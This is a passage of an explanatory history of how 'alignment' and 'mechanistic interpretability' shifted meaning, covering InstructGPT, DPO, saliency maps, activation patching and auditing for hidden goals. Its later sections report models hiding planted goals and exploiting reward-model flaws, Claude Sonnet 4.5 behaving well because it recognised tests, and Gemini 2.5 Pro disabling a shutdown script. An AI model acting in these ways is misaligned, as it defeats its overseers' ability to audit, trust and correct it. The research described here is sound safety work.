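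The prompt also made small models worse at other tasks, presumably by confusing them, but had little or no such effect on large models. This kind of loss is called an "alignment tax", and it soon became a practical concern at OpenAI.

### InstructGPT

GPT-3 often failed to do what people asked because it had learned to continue text. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it replied with more requests for stories. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to produce InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that wrote the story.

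Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the definition of alignment had "historically been a vague and confusing topic". They wanted models to follow the user's intentions, including both explicit instructions and things a user takes for granted, such as truthful answers. To test this, they adopted Anthropic's three criteria and then had to find something to measure for each.

They relied on labellers to judge helpfulness, and their main measure of success was how often labellers preferred a model's output. They couldn't measure honesty because they had no way to read a model's beliefs and compare them with its statements. Instead they measured truthfulness, using a set of test questions and a check for invented facts in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the user's text. At first they asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but this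 required too much speculation about how people would use the output, so they had labellers look for more specific faults, such as sexual or violent content. These substitutions are sensible, but they measure something narrower than the definition.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They wrote example answers for the first round of fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked four to nine outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking was an efficient way to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier versions of the models on OpenAI's website.

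Labellers preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. In tasks that called for answers based only on the user's text, InstructGPT models invented facts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. They were no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

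Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model was better at giving people the kind of answer they had asked for, which mattered more to OpenAI's customers than size. It was not more knowledgeable than GPT-3, and on the truthfulness questions it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size.

Training the largest InstructGPT model also took little computing, less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. Russell had predicted in the previous decade that industry would have solid economic incentives to work on value alignment, and OpenAI was now reporting one.

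The training at first made InstructGPT models worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They considered it a safety concern because people have an incentive to use unaligned models if aligned ones are less capable, and that incentive may persist when AI systems are far more powerful. To reduce the tax, they continued some ordinary pretraining during reinforcement learning, so that the model was trained both to score well with the reward model and to predict text from its original training material. This removed most of the loss, although the model still lagged behind GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, worked less well.

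### Whose preferences?

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned InstructGPT to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The labellers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers influenced the labellers' judgements by writing the instructions and answering questions about difficult cases. OpenAI's customers also influenced these judgements by supplying most of the prompts, and the company had chosen those customers from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts.

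These groups can want different things. For example, a customer who builds an app may want users to spend as much time on it as possible, which the users may not want. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that labellers, researchers or customers were the right people to decide, and thought it impossible to align a system to everyone's preferences at once.

The InstructGPT researchers also wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even if the result could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The researchers had asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the researchers really cared about.

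Ouyang and colleagues still gave the original problem as a reason for their work, though they acknowledged that by working on current models they were "not directly facing" problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They defended the work as practice that would show which techniques succeed, and noted that proposals such as amplification and safety debate use RLHF as a building block. They had adopted the method and the name, but none of their measurements tested progress on the original problem.

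### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF remained awkward to run because developers had to train a separate reward model and then generate text from the language model throughout reinforcement learning, which took a lot of computation and was often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to avoid both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The method, known as DPO, starts from the exact solution to the RLHF problem, in which the best policy π gives an output y a probability proportional to ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). As before, ρ is the model before this training and r is the reward.

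To turn these quantities into probabilities, one has to divide by their sum over every possible output, Z(x), which is far too large a sum to compute. But solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

So every policy implies a reward function, under which an output scores highly if the policy has made it more likely than it was at the start. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both outputs answer the same input x, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels. If a person chose output A and rejected output B, the loss is

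loss = −log σ(β log [π(A | x) / ρ(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / ρ(B | x)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference into a probability. Training reduces the average of this loss over all the comparisons. The computation needs only the probabilities that the two models give to outputs already in the dataset.

Before training, π and ρ are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the difference between the logarithms becomes 1.39. At β = 0.1, the predicted probability rises only to about 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63, so training continues to raise the probability of A relative to that of B. Training makes the largest corrections on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting,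 the model's text could degenerate.

They tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for conventional RLHF. People who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. The models were small by the standards of the time, and GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did unless it was also asked which was more concise. But DPO was far simpler to use than RLHF and seemed to work at least as well. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes it as more stable and much less complex.

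DPO also made it easier to forget where the preferences had come from. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public collections of comparisons, and did so themselves. For dialogue they used 170,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected to train its helpful and harmless assistant. The questions that Ouyang and colleagues asked about their 40 contractors still apply to such collections, but a developer can download one and train a model on it without answering them, meeting a labeller or reading the labellers' instructions.

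The DPO paper uses "align" to mean fitting a model to preference data. Rafailov and colleagues describe control over a model's behaviour as crucial to building safe systems, but their open questions concern topics such as unfamiliar inputs, over-optimisation and larger models. None concerns a system more capable than the people who supply the preferences. This is the clearest case so far of dilution, though the technique could still help someone working on the original problem.

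### How "aligned" came to mean "trained this way"

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an Anthropic paper, had already used "unaligned model" for a plain language model that had not gone through RLHF. The same paper expressed concern that such techniques might make models aligned only "on the surface", so it used the word more as a convenient label than as a claim of success. Later papers often used the label without repeating the concern. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DPO as an "alternative alignment method", and the title of *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) treats alignment as something an algorithm does. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) cites a paper on the "direct distillation" of alignment. Distillation means training one model on the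 output of another.

If alignment is defined as an algorithm, a model is aligned once the algorithm has run, even if it still deceives its users. Under most earlier definitions, that would be a contradiction. Engineers find this usage convenient because they need a short way to distinguish a raw language model from the version customers will use. But it misleads readers who take "aligned" to mean that the model now has the intended goals.

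Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) made a related complaint in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, that "alignment" is an "empty signifier". This was the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's name for a term that has no fixed meaning and can therefore unite people who want different things. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but a developer who wants to do it has to decide what to ask labellers. Kirk and colleagues sorted the methods by whether labellers are asked about quality in general or about named traits, and by whether they are told what to look for or left to interpret it themselves.

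| | Developers define the terms ("prescriptive") | Labellers interpret the terms ("descriptive") |
|---|---|---|
| General quality ("broad") | Choose the best summary, with detailed guidance on what makes a summary good | Choose the better of two chatbot answers, with no further guidance |
| Named traits ("specific") | Rate safety according to a company's written rules | Choose the more helpful or harmless answer, with no definition of either word |

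Kirk and colleagues placed Stiennon and colleagues' summaries in the top left and Anthropic's assistant in the bottom right. The Anthropic researchers had written that they mostly let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A good part of what "helpful, honest, and harmless" meant in practice therefore came from whoever did the labelling, although the phrase sounds like a specification.

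Kirk and colleagues asked developers to say which cell of the table they had chosen and why, but did not recommend one themselves. They praised Ouyang and colleagues for describing how labellers, researchers and the company had influenced InstructGPT. They were especially wary of asking people for their preferences without guidance, because the method looks democratic but may leave a few American crowdworkers to supply the "human values". They were concerned with whose preferences count, whereas the early question was how to supervise a machine that surpasses its overseers. They listed existential risk last, among "far-future notions", in a footnote on what people take alignment to mean.

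### Six problems with one name

The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on human autonomy, found the same confusion among people who worry about AI risk. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, listed six different problems that at least some of them call "the alignment problem":

1. preventing AI agents from developing aims of their own and taking over;
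2. making an AI's reasoning intelligible to people;
3. making AI good at solving problems as its users or designers specify them;
4. ensuring that AI strengthens human agency and does not erode it;
5. teaching advanced agents a human utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes as people would;
6. ensuring that AI leads to good long-term outcomes for society.

Anyone who treats one of these as the whole problem relies on a theory, usually unstated, about how it relates to the others. Grietzer's main example is a view he associates with researchers at Berkeley in the late 2010s, which reduced everything to the fifth problem. On this view, an advanced agent either has human values or is motivated to take over, so teaching it human values would prevent a takeover and secure a good future. Grietzer doubted both steps. People can be kind to their friends without knowing everything their friends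 care about, so a machine may not need a complete account of human values to be safe. A machine could also fully understand human values without caring about them.

Training methods such as RLHF and DPO mostly address the third problem, reliability. According to Grietzer, many mainstream researchers regard steady progress on reliability as alignment work, while people at the centre of the AI risk community dismiss it as capability research labelled as safety. He thought the two sides could argue usefully only if each explained how it expected progress on reliability to affect the danger of a takeover.

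One commenter on the essay blamed the slogan "RLHF is an alignment technique", saying the wider field had taken it to mean that alignment was about reliability. The commenter's evidence was one conference workshop, so this explanation is plausible but weakly supported. Another objected that a language model has no goals and can no more be aligned with its user than an axe can. A third defended the broad use of "alignment" by comparing it to "ethics", a useful name for a field that covers both how to allocate donor organs and whether moral claims can be true.

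### Understanding an instruction and following it

One way to settle the dispute about reliability is to use Christiano's distinction between understanding instructions and following them. By that test, training counts as alignment only if it gets a model to follow instructions it already understands.

Much of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 seems to have come from making better use of abilities the model already had. GPT-3 did considerably better when its prompt contained good examples, which suggests it could already do many of the tasks. When asked to explain a piece of code, GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. More than 96 per cent of the InstructGPT training data was in English, so the training probably taught the model to use the French it had already learned, rather than teaching it enough French to write a story about a frog. But InstructGPT had trouble with instructions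 that combined several conditions, such as listing ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Fixing that might well require more capability.

The test is hard to apply because it depends on what a model understands, which developers mostly have to infer from its behaviour. A model that ignores an instruction may not have understood it, or may have understood it and done something else. The test also doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so getting a weak chatbot to answer in two paragraphs counts as alignment if the chatbot understood the request, even though the work may not help with supervising a stronger system.

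Not everyone in industry accepts the distinction between alignment and capability. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), a paper from IBM, argues that alignment research has concentrated too much on generic helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The first scope it adds is competence, meaning the knowledge, skills and behaviour a model needs for its intended purpose. An insurance company that teaches a model the terms of its policies would be aligning it in IBM's sense, but only making it more capable in Christiano's.

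### Is a flatterer aligned?

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a plan for a restaurant whose rent is higher than its likely revenue. One answer calls the plan exciting, and another points out the problem with the rent. If most labellers choose the first answer, the reward model will learn to score praise highly, and DPO will directly make praise more probable. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that labellers' preferences had similarly made InstructGPT too cautious. They had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the model learned to hedge even when the answer was fairly clear. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately.

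If "aligned" means that a model has been through preference fine-tuning, the flattering model is aligned, and it will do well in comparisons with other models. It isn't aligned under Ouyang and colleagues' stated definition, because a user who asks about a business plan presumably intends to get a truthful answer. Yet it would score well on their main measure, labeller preference, and their truthfulness tests might miss the flattery, since calling a plan exciting doesn't invent a fact. Askell and colleagues would call the model neither honest nor helpful, as they define help by a person's best interests. But the training data may still reward flattery if labellers decide for themselves what counts as helpful.

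The early definitions disagree as well. The chatbot fails MIRI's 2014 definition because encouraging someone to lose their savings isn't a beneficial goal, and it fails Yudkowsky's because the outcome is bad. It also fails Russell's if people value the truth about their plans more than a pleasant conversation. But MIRI's 2016 wording refers to the interests of the operators, and a flattering chatbot may serve those very well if the operator is a company that earns more when users keep chatting. Bostrom's control problem doesn't arise, since the chatbot is not superintelligent.

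Under intent alignment, the answer depends on the chatbot's motive. If it is trying to help and wrongly believes that the user only wants encouragement, it is aligned but mistaken, like the assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. If it is trying to win approval, it is not aligned, even when the plan deserves the praise. Preference data can't distinguish between these cases because it records only which answer people chose. Christiano's test, in which the developer asks the chatbot to list the plan's faults, helps a little. If the chatbot mentions the rent, it knew about the problem and training it to speak up is alignment, but if it still can't find the fault, it needs more capability.

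A labeller who had run a restaurant would probably have noticed the rent and chosen the other answer. The chatbot's flattery is a small example of the problem that worried Christiano and his colleagues before 2020, in which the people giving feedback can't tell good work from work that only looks good. More comparisons from the same labellers would teach the chatbot to flatter more reliably.

### The word in 2025 and 2026

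By 2025 the whole stage of training after pretraining was also called "post-training". *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) divides it into five parts: fine-tuning, alignment, reasoning, efficiency, and integration and adaptation. The survey uses "alignment" to mean ethical coherence and agreement with human preferences. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) also uses the broader name and lists alignment with users' intentions alongside better reasoning and factual accuracy.

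Part of the reason is probably that developers now do much more after pretraining than fit a model to preferences. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, got much of their skill at multi-step problems from reinforcement learning. In mathematics or programming, a computer can often check the answers, so no one has to say which they prefer. "Alignment" is an odd name for that kind of training, though some writers use it. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, defines post-training as supervised fine-tuning followed by preference fine-tuning, and discusses both "reasoning alignment" and "preference-based alignment".

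In these works, "post-training" has replaced "alignment" as the name of the stage, and "alignment" now names one part of it, usually preference fine-tuning. It is unclear how widely this holds across the field, because no systematic count of the senses in which researchers use "alignment" has turned up. The large recent studies of the literature measured other things. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of papers at ten leading conferences in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The study used language models to sort 69,290 papers by topic, and its definition of safety covers aligning highly capable systems along with interpreting and securing them, so the result doesn't show what researchers meant by "alignment". *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 102,329 papers to see how closely safety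 and ethics researchers work together.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword at five major conferences up to 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Most of this literature therefore appeared after InstructGPT, and many of its authors may have first come across alignment as a way to train chatbots, which would help explain why the newer sense spread so easily.

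The broader sense has survived alongside the newer one. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) cites two reviews that treat alignment as a technique for training language models, and a third that gives it four criteria: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a plan to examine at least 30 "alignment papers" for weaknesses in their methods. RLHF is only one of four areas the sample will come from, along with robustness, safety evaluation, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is computing from its internal parts.

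## Interpretability: from attribution to reverse engineering and partly back, 2013–2026

By 2013, computer vision researchers were drawing maps of attribution, which scores how much each pixel, word or internal part contributed to a network's output. The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" only appeared in 2020, when Chris Olah coined it to separate his work from those maps. People often tell the story in the opposite order, with safety researchers setting out to read the computation inside a network and mainstream machine learning then diluting the idea into attribution.

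### Which pixels matter

The simplest attribution method is the saliency map, a picture of how sensitive a network's answer is to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew such maps for a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. For each category c, the network gives an image I a score S_c(I). They calculated how fast the score changes as each pixel changes, starting from a particular image I₀:

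w = ∂S_c/∂I, evaluated at I₀.

A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its derivative, |w|. Computing it is quick because it takes a single backward pass through the network.

Suppose an image has three pixels and the score for "dog" is S = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃. The derivatives are 2, −1 and 3, and the saliencies are their absolute values, 2, 1 and 3. Brightening the third pixel by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.3, more than the same change to either of the others. Because this model is linear, its saliency map is the same for every image. Deep networks are nonlinear, so Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network with a linear function close to one image. Each map is therefore reliable only for small changes to that image.

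If the pixel values are 0.9, 0.4 and 0, the third pixel has the highest saliency but adds nothing to the score. A saliency map shows which pixels would affect the score most if they changed, and these may not be the pixels that contributed most to it. Some later methods therefore multiply each derivative by the pixel's value. In the example, this gives 1.8, −0.4 and 0, which add up to the score of 1.4.

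Simonyan and colleagues wanted to know what a network had learned about how objects look. They also used saliency maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, but their network was trained only on category labels, without marked object locations. Other researchers hoped that attribution would help them debug models, detect bias and satisfy regulators. None of these aims depended on the idea that machines might surpass their overseers.

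### Maps that ignored the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps depended on what the network had learned. This is hard to judge by eye, because a map that highlights the bird in an image seems to explain why the network answered "bird".

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) tested whether maps of the pixels that influence an image classifier's output depend on what the classifier has learned. The first test replaced a trained classifier's parameters with random numbers, block by block from output to input, and redrew the maps after each of the 17 stages. A map that explains a trained network should change drastically once the training is gone. The second test trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained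 on the correct labels. If an explanation of a medical diagnosis stays the same when the network is trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which takes derivatives at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. But guided backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives on the way back through the network, produced almost the same picture however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Its pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

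Methods that multiply the derivative by the pixel value did better in a statistical comparison than on visual inspection. If the weights in the three-pixel example are replaced with random weights of −1, 2 and 0.5, the products become −0.9, 0.8 and 0. The first two values have changed completely, but the third pixel is still blank. In the same way, a dark background stays dark and the outline of the object shows through even when the weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird after randomising several blocks, although a statistical comparison that accounted for plus and minus signs showed almost no resemblance to the original map once they had randomised the top layers.

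*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the parameter test depend on the images used. On specially built tasks with several objects in each image, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either. Such disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a network would be. But Adebayo and colleagues' warning about visual inspection still holds, because a map can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the model. Such a map could falsely reassure someone checking an AI system for dangerous goals.

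### Reading the computation

Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In March 2020, he and his colleagues began a series of posts in which the term "mechanistic interpretability" first appeared in public, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024). At the time, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which faced growing scepticism. Olah has since confirmed more than once that he chose the term to distinguish his work from saliency maps.

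His team wanted to reverse-engineer networks, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They looked for features, which are properties the network represents internally, such as a curve in part of an image. They also studied how connections combine simple features into more complex ones. A small group of connected features that does a particular job is called a circuit.

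*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) had already set out the safety rationale. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. Its first argument is that interpretability "gives you a mulligan", a golf term for a second try at a shot. Developers could examine a system before releasing it and, if it had learned "some sort of potentially dangerous proxy" for the intended goal, discard it and start again.

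Hubinger also quotes Olah and his co-authors on the limits of learning from human feedback. They worried that a problem might not "surface strongly in the training regime where humans are giving feedback". If people could see how a model reached its decisions, they could give feedback on the reasoning as well as on the answer. But they also saw a danger that a model trained to look good in an interpretability tool might end up "fooling us".

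Olah's most ambitious hope was to avoid building agents. People would train a network to predict data, read what it had learned about the world, and act on that knowledge themselves. He called this "microscope AI" and thought it unlikely to compete with agents. But he thought people could translate a whole network into code they could understand, even if the code was as long as the Linux kernel. Many others in AI safety doubted this.

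The 2019 argument was that inspection would help as long as the AI was not actively trying to deceive the inspectors' tools, so it did not cover systems that hid their goals from those tools. Later statements were bolder. Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, wrote that working out what models are thinking "seems like a task of overriding importance". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) listed monitoring and auditing AI systems for "potentially unsafe cognition" among the field's applications. Its many contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, so the original rationale was still taken seriously well beyond the group that first proposed it.

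### Activation patching

To show that part of a network causes a behaviour, researchers have to change that part and see what happens. The standard method is activation patching. An activation is a number or set of numbers that an internal part of the network produces while processing an input.

1. The researcher gives the model the prompt "The capital of France is" and stores all its activations.
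2. The researcher then gives it a prompt that differs in one word, "The capital of Italy is", and records its answer.
3. The model processes the Italian prompt again, but this time the researcher overwrites one activation with the stored value from the French prompt. The rest of the network continues from there.
4. The researcher measures how far the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris, then repeats the process for other parts of the network.

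Let m be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". Suppose m is 4 on the French prompt and −3 on the Italian one. If patching one part raises m from −3 to 1.9, that part has restored

(1.9 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.7

of the difference. It probably carries much of the information about which country the prompt mentions. If m stays at −3, the part may be irrelevant, but it is also possible that other parts have compensated for the change. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes the results harder to interpret.

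Patching needs a separate run for every part, which is slow in a large model. Researchers found a shortcut in the same derivative that Simonyan and colleagues had used:

change in m ≈ (a_France − a_Italy) × ∂m/∂a,

where a is the activation and the derivative comes from the Italian prompt. If the activation differs by 2 between the prompts and the derivative is 2.3, the estimated change is 4.6, close to the true change of 4.9. One backward pass provides the derivatives for every part at once. The researcher can then patch the most promising parts properly.

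Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to mark a contrast with gradient attribution, but Saphra and Wiegreffe note that by 2024 gradient attribution had become one of the tools of mechanistic research. This changed what the word covers but hardly diluted it, since researchers use the gradient to help find the mechanisms they were already looking for.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe also found that researchers disagreed about where patching came from. In a popular guide to the field, the prominent mechanistic interpretability researcher Neel Nanda credited a 2022 paper, but two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, before most of the mechanistic community started working on language models. The disagreement reflects a split between two research communities, and Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use across the two.

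| Meaning | What counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, explaining how it gets from input to output |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights or activations |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

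For example, when a language model reads "ABABA", it can predict "B" by finding an earlier "A" and copying what came next. Researchers traced this to parts of the network that they named induction heads. The explanation is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense because it describes internal parts and what they cause. A probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, meets only the broad technical definition. It may show that the activations contain a word's grammatical role without showing that the model uses that information. Under the two cultural definitions, a paper's method doesn't determine whether it counts as mechanistic.

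Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, had been using probes and studying individual neurons since about 2016. Their 2018 workshop on the subject immediately became one of the most popular at their conferences. The second community began studying language models around 2021, when researchers from Olah's group, many of them now at Anthropic, turned from images to text. Many of the newcomers had no background in language processing, or even in machine learning. They came because they thought language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models could reduce it.

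Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly shared their work on forums such as LessWrong, in online chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many established interpretability researchers did not know that this newer community existed. Once they did, several complained publicly that it was rediscovering their methods.

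Many of the older researchers then adopted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the attractions included students looking for advisers, charities with millions of dollars in research grants, and free pizza. This is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence of anyone's motives, citing mostly grant databases, press coverage and social media posts, including a professor's remark that aspiring doctoral students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Both come from the older community, though they praise the newcomers' energy and credit them with making the whole field popular.

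Most academic work on interpretability in 2024 did not use the label "mechanistic". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science and found 960 publications for "interpretable machine learning" in 2024, and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". The count of 23 is certainly too low, because the database leaves out blogs and forums, where much of the mechanistic work appeared, and a search by name misses papers that use the methods without the label.

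Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say the main aim of mechanistic interpretability is to improve AI safety and trust. They emphasise risks in fields such as medicine and law, where someone needs to check an AI system's decisions. They use "safety" more broadly than Olah does, and their reasons for wanting interpretability are close to those people had given for attribution.

This is partly dilution. A linguist who has studied grammar in neural networks since 2016 and now calls the work mechanistic has adopted safety researchers' name without their focus on existential safety. But the linguist's methods are older than the name, and the research never had a safety purpose for dilution to remove. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed a strict definition that would exclude much of this work. It requires explanations to be causal, falsifiable by experiment, and accurate about what happens inside the model.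 It does not require any connection to existential safety, so even this definition would preserve the method without the problem that motivated safety researchers.

### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and their colleagues at Anthropic introduced a reverse-engineering method called attribution graphs. Each graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes to answer one prompt.

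Neurons make poor units for such a diagram because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model to express the same computation in a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. This kind of decomposition is called dictionary learning. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then removed the weak connections to make the diagram readable.

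When Anthropic's language model, Claude, was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas becoming active before the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This supports the graph's account, because the swap should not have had that effect on a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

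The researchers also studied a version of Claude that colleagues had trained to pursue a secret goal. It avoided revealing the goal when asked, but the graphs showed features related to the goal influencing its answers. This is very close to what Olah had hoped for in 2019, with a form of attribution directly serving the original rationale, although the researchers already knew what the goal was.

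They said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published mostly successful cases. The graph also describes the substitute model, which does not reproduce the original exactly, so the graph could miss an important step. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind later argued that dictionary learning had made limited progress towards reverse engineering "at best", and they saw no sign that its errors were going away.

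### Looking for a planted goal

A real auditor would not know the goal in advance. Olah's team at OpenAI had tried to reproduce that situation with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher had to work out what had changed, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the network's mistakes.

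Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic ran a much more demanding version in 2025, training a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models used in RLHF. The model first learned from invented documents that reward models gave higher scores to responses with certain quirks, such as chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. Further training taught it to exploit some of these supposed biases, and it then began to exploit others it had only seen in the documents. It also learned not to disclose this behavior.

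Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that could examine its parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would, did not.

This is the most direct test of the original rationale, because the model concealed a goal in conversation and the teams had to discover it. But it does not show how much interpretability contributed. The successful teams combined several methods, and access to the training data may have mattered as much as access to the model's internals. With only four teams, one failure could also have been bad luck.

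The auditors also knew there was something to find. Developers checking an ordinary model can't be sure of that, so they may stop too early or mistake something harmless for a secret goal. Nobody had trained the model to defeat interpretability tools, so the audit didn't test Hubinger's 2019 condition. A goal that researchers plant in a few rounds of training may also be easier to find than one that develops gradually in a much more capable system.

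### The pragmatic turn

By late 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team would work directly on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The team would measure its progress with practical tests on current models, which it called proxy tasks. It asked whether this was still mechanistic interpretability and answered, "We would say no, it is not," though it added that it did not much care what people called the team.

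Its main example came from Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. They then used a technique called steering, subtracting this direction from the activations as the model worked, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent.

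The tests had given a false picture of the model, and researchers corrected that picture by changing the model's internal state. This serves the original rationale very well, although the researchers had not reverse-engineered anything and only partly understood what was happening inside the model. Google DeepMind acknowledged that interventions of this kind can have side effects. Some of the 8 per cent might reflect damage done by the steering rather than behaviour the model would show outside a test.

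The team was also disappointed by its own work on sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning that breaks a model's activations into features. It had spent much of 2024 on them and had improved the standard measures of how accurately the features reproduced the activations, but came to doubt that the measures meant much. It had also expected detectors built from these features to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders did not beat simple steering on Sonnet 4.5 either. The team still found them useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal.

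Researchers could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a list of maths problems, even after researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

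Nanda explained the change of direction in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). Introducing an interview with him published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin wrote that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" and saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Nanda told the organisation, "I have become a big convert to probes." Researchers in natural language processing had been using probes for almost a decade, but Nanda wanted them for a different purpose, as part of a collection of methods that would together give people more confidence in a system's safety.

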